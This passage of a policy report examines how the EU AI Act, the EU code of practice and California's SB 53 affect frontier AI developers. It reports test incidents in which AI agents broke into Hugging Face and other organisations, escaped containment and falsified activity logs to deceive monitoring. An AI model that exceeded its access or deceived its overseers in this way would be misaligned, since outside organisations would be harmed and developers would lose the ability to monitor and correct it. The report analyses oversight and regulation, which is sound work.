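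Changes over time are more useful, because they account for each company's starting point. The only company whose overall grade had risen since the previous edition, in winter 2025, was Meta, which was not a full signatory. Its grade rose from D to D+, and it moved from sixth place to fourth. xAI, which had signed the chapter most relevant to the index, fell from fourth to seventh. For the first time, it also did not answer the survey, so its lower grade may partly reflect missing information.

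This comparison has a baseline problem, much like the 33/50 programme's. The previous edition came out several months after the first companies signed, so its grades may already have reflected improvements made in order to sign. The institute also added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use, which could have lowered a company's grade even if its conduct had not changed.

Mistral, which is based in France, signed the whole code but came last. That doesn't mean it broke the code. The safety chapter applies to Mistral only if it has a systemic-risk model, and enforcement for its older models has not begun. Even if the chapter applies, Mistral could have given the AI Office a framework without publishing it in full. Mistral also didn't answer the survey, so the experts had little to grade. However, it had promised in Seoul to publish a framework, and neither METR nor the institute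 found one.

Meta improved without signing the code, which is consistent with the Act mattering more than the code, since the Act's duties apply to Meta whether or not it signs. But the index can't separate the Act's effect from that of California's SB 53, which began to apply to large developers during the same period, or from any commercial reasons Meta may have had to publish more.

The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published fuller frameworks as the European and American deadlines approached, but that all except xAI had weakened or dropped promises to pause. Meta expanded its framework and backed away from its promise in the same revision, in April 2026.

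The code may have encouraged both trends. It requires detail, which makes frameworks longer, and commits signatories to follow what they write. Breaking a promise to pause had risked only a company's reputation, but under the code it could also cause trouble with a regulator, so a cautious lawyer might advise removing the promise. The code can't be the whole explanation, because Meta weakened its promise without signing and OpenAI added its clause on competitors before the code was final.

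The institute's own views could affect the grades. It chose the indicators, one of which records whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence. The experts did the grading, but some of them also campaign for stricter rules. This probably lowers every company's grade, which matters less when comparing companies. It may matter more for Mistral, which lost credit partly because its leaders play down the most extreme risks.

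Other changes in conduct are harder to observe. Companies send their model reports to the AI Office, so outsiders cannot easily compare them with the safety reports that companies already published. Clear cases of companies delaying European releases because of these duties are also hard to find. Meta said in July 2024 that it would withhold some models from the EU because regulation there was unpredictable, but the duties began a year later, and the main dispute was about personal data.

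### Requests for information since August 2026

The index uses evidence collected up to 3 June 2026, so it cannot show any effect of enforcement, which began two months later. The AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate models, order changes and impose fines. The table lists the office's main public steps up to 6 December.

| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| 2 August | Enforcement powers begin, and the office opens channels for complaints and whistleblowers |
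| 24 August | First formal requests for information to developers |
| By 9 October | Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after their models attacked outside organisations |
| November | Further questions to both companies |
| Early December | Commission assesses their replies |

The August requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that not every developer received one. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, explained that the Commission had already been in close contact with some developers.

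The October requests followed two incidents during testing, in which the OpenAI model attacked Hugging Face and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily. The AI Office judged the documents insufficient and made formal requests.

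This is a rare case of one authority trying a voluntary approach and then a binding one with the same companies. The AI Office could insist on answers only after its powers began. Neither the documents nor the replies are public, so it is still unclear how much more the companies disclosed. Both companies were investigated even though they had signed the code.

The European Commission's questions required the companies to list every instance in which a model had broken out of containment, say whether this had affected the EU, and explain what they had changed in their risk assessments and safety practices, according to its *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. Uuk (2026) writes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

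The duty to report incidents may have changed what OpenAI told the authorities. Euractiv reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face hack under the Act. But according to Gao, Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the hack from a company blog post. Both accounts can be true if OpenAI notified the EU after the post was published.

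The Act may not cover the incidents. Lawyers told Euronews that its research exemption applies to the testing of unreleased models. If they are right, the Act could require a company to control the risks of a model it sells, but not while the same model is being tested before release, even if it escapes from the test. The Commission could still ask about the incidents, but it would have difficulty fining anyone for them.

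The AI Office also has few people to check what companies tell it. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). In an open letter summarised by Uuk, campaigners, researchers and members of the European Parliament warn that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations, for example about how much computing power they used. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify these claims.

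The possible penalties are much more serious than those behind Britain's modern slavery statements. In September a Commission spokesperson said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could begin in December, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). By 6 December the Commission had not publicly fined a developer or ordered a model off the market under these powers.

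Shimshack and Ward found that one extra fine for water pollution greatly reduced violations at other plants in the same state. A first fine from the AI Office might likewise lead other AI developers to take the office more seriously, while a long investigation without a result could have the opposite effect.

### Smaller developers on Hugging Face

Most developers are too small to appear in the AI Safety Index, but many share their work on Hugging Face. In *Studying AI Act Mentions*, Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026) searched for references to the Act in more than 4.2 million Hugging Face cards, the pages on which owners describe the models, datasets and applications they share. The search covered public items created up to 2 September 2026, a month after enforcement began. Two people separately classified every matching card and agreed on 95 percent of them.

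About one card in 3,000, or 1,394 in total, referred to the Act in a relevant way. Of the 1,012 model cards among them, 94 percent made a statement about compliance or responsibility, often in a sentence or two. Some owners claimed to comply, while others said users were responsible for complying. The statements were mostly about who had to comply and seldom explained how anyone had done so.

The low figure does not mean that nearly all small developers are breaking the law. Many of the models are not general-purpose, a card can contain the required information without naming the Act, and owners may deal with legal questions outside the card. Developers of free open-source models without systemic risk need only a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. To qualify for this exemption, they must also allow unrestricted use and publish details of the model. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues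 suspect that some owners rely on it without meeting these conditions.

Some owners misunderstood the law. One claimed that a model was not general-purpose because the Act sets a threshold for the computing power used in training and the model fell below it. That threshold appears only in the Commission's non-binding guidelines. A hobbyist, without the lawyers a large developer has to catch such a mistake, may never learn of it unless someone complains.

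Other users did little to enforce the Act. The study found 15 discussions alleging violations, ten of them started by one person. Other users reported that person for spam in three of the discussions, and the owners hid two.

At least one developer changed what it offered. The owners of Stable Diffusion, a family of image generators, retired versions 2.0 and 2.1 and gave the Act's upcoming requirements as one reason. Both versions dated from 2022 and newer ones had replaced them, so the owners probably gave up little by retiring them.

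## California's SB 53

California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to write their own safety rules and follow them. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The EU's code describes in some detail what its signatories should do, while SB 53 leaves most of that to each company. The state can seek a fine from a company that breaks its own rules.

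### A self-written promise with legal force

The Act, quoted in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten topics, including setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities, reducing the risks it finds, using outside testers, protecting unreleased models from theft and managing the risks of using a model inside the company. The Act sets no minimum standard for any of them, so a company could promise very little and still comply, as German companies did when they had to set targets for women in management and chose zero.

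The Act covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had combined revenue above $500 million in the previous year. An earlier version set that figure at $100 million and would have required independent audits from 2030. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, lawmakers raised the figure and dropped the audits to address opponents' concerns.

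| Duty | Who has it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | Large developers | Since 1 January 2026, with a review at least once a year |
| Publish a changed framework and a justification | Large developers | 30 days after a material change |
| Publish a report on a new or substantially modified model | All frontier developers; large ones must summarise their risk assessments | At or before release |
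| Send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Large developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
| Report a critical safety incident to the state | All frontier developers | 15 days after discovering it |
| Alert an authority, such as the police, if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | All frontier developers | 24 hours |

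The Act also forbids companies from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, for example through a cyberattack that a model carries out without human oversight.

Only large developers face fines under the Act. A smaller company that has trained a frontier model must still report critical incidents, but the Act sets no fine for failing to do so.

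The state has no routine way to find out whether a company is following its framework. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, concludes that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

The whistleblower rules therefore matter more than they would under a law with inspectors. They protect employees who tell the attorney general, a federal authority or a colleague with the power to act about a breach of the law or a serious danger. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

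However, these protections apply only to employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility. A software engineer outside the safety team who noticed that colleagues had skipped a promised test would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place.

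### The $1 million ceiling

A court can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation, depending on the violation's severity. Only the attorney general can sue for the fine. Under the French vigilance law, by contrast, unions and campaigners can take a company to court.

SB 53 caps the fine for one violation, *F* in the decision rule *C < pF + R + qL*, at $1 million. The smallest company subject to the fine takes in that much revenue in less than 18 hours. A developer with annual revenue of $20 billion takes it in in about 26 minutes. The EU could fine the same developer up to $600 million.

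Suppose, using invented figures, that keeping a promise would delay a model and cost its developer $50 million. If the attorney general has a 20 percent chance of detecting and proving a breach, the expected fine, *pF*, is $200,000. The Act doesn't specify how to count violations, so a court might treat a 30-day breach as 30 violations. That would raise the expected fine to $6 million, still far less than the cost of keeping the promise.

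The fine is better suited to the duty to publish. A report on a new model costs little to write, particularly if the company has already done the testing, so even a modest chance of a $1 million fine could make it worth publishing on time. The British government has proposed similar fines for missing modern slavery statements. Those fines would probably produce more statements but little change in supply chains.

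Most of the incentive to keep an expensive promise therefore has to come from reputation, *R*, and the threat of stricter regulation, *qL*. SB 53 may strengthen both, because breaking a promise now also breaks the law, and a clear breach would give lawmakers a reason to pass the audit requirement they dropped in 2025.

A company can also avoid a breach by changing the promise. As worded, the 30-day deadline seems to let a developer relax a rule, release a model under the relaxed rule and publish the change afterwards. SB 53 makes it riskier to break a promise secretly but does little to discourage a company from weakening one openly.

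### The GPT-5.3-Codex complaint

The first public test of the law began in February 2026, about five weeks after it took effect, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. It was the first model OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released it without safeguards that the framework required (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

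The dispute is about one row of a table in OpenAI's framework. For models rated High in cybersecurity, the safeguards column has an instruction to "require" protection against misalignment before large-scale use inside the company. Misalignment here means the model causes harm, for example by sabotaging research, without a malicious user directing it. The column doesn't mention how autonomous the model has to be.

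According to the neighbouring column, which describes the risk, a model able to get around OpenAI's controls could be dangerous "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. OpenAI argues that this condition also applies to the safeguards, so a model needs them only if it has both abilities. The Midas Project argues that the High rating alone is enough to require them.

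OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the model's safety report, calls the framework's wording "ambiguous" and says OpenAI will clarify the intended meaning in future versions. OpenAI told Nolan it was confident it had complied with SB 53. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous" to him and that OpenAI had neither followed its plan nor updated it before the release.

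The framework's text fits the stricter interpretation somewhat better, under which OpenAI should have written a safeguards report despite the model's limited autonomy. The framework lists a lack of autonomous capability among the arguments that can be used in such a report, which suggests that limited autonomy doesn't remove the need for one. An earlier commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, also described cybersecurity as the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI's interpretation still has some support in the text, because it makes sense to require a safeguard only where the risk it addresses exists.

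Even under its own interpretation, OpenAI had to know whether the model had long-range autonomy. It acknowledged having no robust tests for this and relied on substitute tests and the judgement of its experts. GPT-5.3-Codex completed 12 of 15 simulated attacks on computer networks, which OpenAI said suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", but it solved none of the multi-stage scenarios in a separate test by the security company Irregular.

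OpenAI was also less cautious about long-range autonomy than about cybersecurity. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that out, but treated long-range autonomy as absent because it had no evidence of it. If it had been as cautious about autonomy, it would have needed the safeguards even under its own interpretation.

OpenAI monitored staff use of the model only after the fact, and it acknowledged in the system card that this would not be adequate for a safeguards report on internal use. If the stricter interpretation is right, that admission is evidence that OpenAI fell short, and it could matter in court.

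Good faith might not be a complete defence either. SB 53 excuses a misleading statement if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances, but the law has no such exception for failing to follow a framework. OpenAI's sincere belief in its interpretation could therefore excuse its statements about complying, but might not excuse any failure to comply.

The attorney general's office told Nolan in February that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. Attorney General Rob Bonta has since announced an inquiry, but it concerns the Hugging Face incident. Until a court rules on the complaint, OpenAI can in practice keep applying its own interpretation, just as companies decided for themselves which models their voluntary pledges covered.

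The case also gives developers a reason to write vaguely, since an ambiguous promise is harder to enforce. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that drafted it. Interpreting safety frameworks the same way would encourage developers to write clearly, but SB 53 does not require courts to do so.

### Why the Hugging Face incident was not reportable

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents entered Hugging Face's systems without permission during an internal test. Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told a state hearing on 10 August that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

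The Act recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

| Critical safety incident | Does the Hugging Face incident fit? |
|---|---|
| Someone gains access to, changes or steals a model's weights, and this causes death or injury | No reported death or injury |
| A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm | No reported harm on that scale |
| A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury | OpenAI lost control, but with no reported death or injury |
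| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Arguably |

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says that SB 53 covers only incidents that injure or kill someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that it excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The statute's exclusion is narrower. It applies only to deception during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", whereas OpenAI's test measured how well its models could hack.

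In late August, after Snow's statement, METR and Redwood Research reported that the agents had falsified parts of their activity logs. That looks like deception aimed at OpenAI's monitoring, in a test not designed to produce it. The state's conclusion is still defensible, because it could argue that the incident did not show a materially higher risk of catastrophe, but the lack of injuries makes that conclusion seem more obvious than it is.

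The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 is not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. A narrow definition of a reportable incident keeps minor events from overwhelming a small office, but this one mostly requires a report only after people have been hurt. The state could therefore not hear about near misses that might help it prevent an injury.

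A reporting duty might not have told the public more. The Act exempts incident reports from California's public records law, and the state will publish only anonymised, combined information, starting in 2027. OpenAI itself disclosed the Hugging Face incident, and Anthropic and Meta then disclosed similar ones. Nobody can tell how typical these cases are, because the public hears only about incidents that a company chooses to disclose or an outsider discovers.

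OpenAI also controlled the terms of the outside investigation. METR and Redwood Research could examine only 18 days of activity, although OpenAI had noticed irregularities as early as May. They agreed not to investigate how well the company's safeguards had worked or how it had responded. Bonta does not have to accept those terms. An incident can fall below the reporting threshold and still involve a breach of the company's framework, so Snow's answer does not settle whether OpenAI broke the law.

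In a multistate letter on 4 August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) criticised OpenAI for not confirming that its supposedly isolated test environment really was isolated.

State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the incident. SB 1047 would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut models down. Wiener has an interest in defending his bill, and an annual audit might not have caught a problem that developed over a few weeks. Still, auditors would have had a legal right to examine the company's safeguards, which METR and Redwood Research had agreed not to examine.

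The incident changed OpenAI's public position. Before SB 53 passed, OpenAI (2025) argued in a letter to the state that regulation like California's would have held back American industry during the space race. A year later, the company asked the state to extend the Act to models in training and evaluation and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). OpenAI was the first major developer to call for changes to the law.

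OpenAI wanted the new duty to cover conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. The duty would then probably cover the Hugging Face incident, but not a model that escaped its test environment without threatening anyone else's data. OpenAI had already disclosed its incident, so it had little left to hide, and the duty would also apply to its rivals.

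### Separate documents for legal compliance

Anthropic and OpenAI now publish separate documents for legal compliance beside their broader voluntary policies. If only the compliance document counts as the company's framework under SB 53, the company can choose which of its promises the state can enforce. The table shows what would then happen to a promise in each document:

| What the company does | Promise in the legal framework | Promise only in the voluntary policy |
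|---|---|---|
| Breaks the promise | Fine of up to $1 million | No fine for the breach itself |
| Makes a misleading statement about keeping it | Possible fine, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith | The same, if the promise concerns catastrophic risk |
| Makes a material change to it | Must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days | No duty to announce the change |

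The ban on misleading statements limits how much a company can gain by separating the documents. Suppose a developer promises in its voluntary policy to pause training at a certain danger level, then reaches that level and keeps training. The attorney general could not seek a fine for the failure to pause, but could seek one if the developer falsely told the public that it was still following the policy. A developer that admitted it had broken the promise would avoid the fine.

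A court might not accept the separation. SB 53 defines a framework by its content, as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework fits that description fairly well. But the Act penalises a developer for breaking "its own frontier AI framework", in the singular, so a company could argue that only the document it published to comply with the Act counts.

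OpenAI's response to the GPT-5.3-Codex complaint is weak evidence that the company thinks SB 53 covers its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI defended its interpretation of the framework and, in the reply that Nolan reports, didn't argue that the law left the document out. But a company might rather tell the public that it kept its promise than that nobody could enforce it.

OpenAI also has a legitimate reason to keep a compliance document separate from its Preparedness Framework. The framework covers harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, while SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk starts at just over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. A framework designed for the larger disasters might not cover all the smaller ones, so a compliance document could widen OpenAI's enforceable promises in some areas while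 leaving out its most ambitious promises.

Keeping the documents separate could also protect ambitious promises. If every published promise carried legal risk, company lawyers would have a reason to remove those that might be hard to keep. Governments around the North Sea accepted stricter targets when the targets were not binding, and AI developers might do the same. But the North Sea declarations led partly to binding rules, whereas SB 53 has no mechanism for moving a promise from the voluntary policy to the enforceable one.

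The separation probably narrows what the state can enforce, especially for promises to pause or halt development, which cost the most to keep and aren't required by the Act. But its effect on conduct is smaller than the table suggests, because a $1 million fine would be a weak reason to keep such a promise even if the promise were in the legal framework.

### How much the law added to existing practice

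According to the Act's findings, publishing a safety framework was already an industry practice among the major developers. The duty to have a framework could have had almost no additional effect on these companies, except to discourage them from withdrawing their frameworks.

The law would make more difference at companies that had published little, but it exempts many of them. Several signatories of the Seoul commitments still had no framework at the end of 2025. IBM and Samsung easily exceed the revenue threshold, but SB 53 applies to them only if they train a model with enough computing power. Their failure to publish a framework counts as a failure of the law only if the law covers them.

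Meta's expansion of its framework in April 2026 is the best candidate for a real change, but Meta faced EU deadlines at the same time, so SB 53 may not have been the cause. Zhu's comparison of framework revisions does not show a clear effect of the law either.

SB 53 probably added more where companies had no established practice. Before 2026, developers could decide whether to tell the state about the risks of models that only their own staff used. Now large developers must send the state regular summaries of any assessments they make of those risks. They can also be fined for misleading the public about safety, although other laws may already have covered some of that conduct.

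The timing of safety reports should be easier to measure. In 2025, Google and xAI each published a safety report weeks after releasing the model it covered. SB 53 prohibits such delays for new frontier models. Researchers could compare the delays before and after January 2026, preferably with models below the computing threshold as a comparison group.

SB 53 defines frontier models by the computing power used in both their original training and later modifications, so OpenAI would now find it harder to argue, as it did, that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. But companies still have some room to avoid a report, because each large developer explains in its own framework how it decides whether an updated model has changed enough to need a new one. A company that requires a large change could release several updates without a new report.

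Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the August hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Anyone can check whether a company has published its framework, but the summaries of internal risks are confidential, and outsiders can't see whether staff follow the framework's procedures.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the law mainly as a way to produce evidence. Lawmakers may lock in rules that don't work if they act too early, or leave the public exposed if they wait. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by trusting companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies verify the companies' claims.

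By that standard, the law could succeed without changing company conduct much in its first year, as long as lawmakers learn enough to write better rules later. The law's verification half is much less developed than its trust half. SB 53 requires companies to submit summaries but doesn't provide for inspectors or auditors to check them. Singer and colleagues also conclude that California needs stronger evaluation and assessment, and must make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents.

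### Laws in New York and Illinois, and California's audit rules

New York and Illinois have passed similar laws based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares the state laws with the EU's approach and companies' voluntary frameworks. It finds that governments broadly agree on the approach but differ on key definitions and on which developers to cover.

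Three laws could raise the expected penalty if more than one state can act on the same conduct. If all three states could fine a company $1 million for one breach, and each had a 20 percent chance of proving it, the expected total would be $600,000, compared with $200,000 under one law. That is still far less than a delay that costs $50 million. The greater benefit may be that more officials can question the company, since any one attorney general might have other priorities.

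The laws could also make it harder to tell what works. A company that operates in all three states may publish one framework that satisfies the strictest law, so an improvement after January 2026 could be a response to any of the three laws or to the EU's rules.

In 2026, California adopted laws that set what the governor's office calls the nation's first standards for independent audits and assessments of AI, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. If auditors test whether developers follow their frameworks, these laws could provide some of the monitoring that SB 53 lacks and raise *p*, the chance that a breach is discovered.

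But vague frameworks could leave these auditors with as little to enforce as Responsible Care's auditors had. An auditor who checked GPT-5.3-Codex could find out how OpenAI monitored its staff's use of the model, but would still have to decide whether the framework required more.
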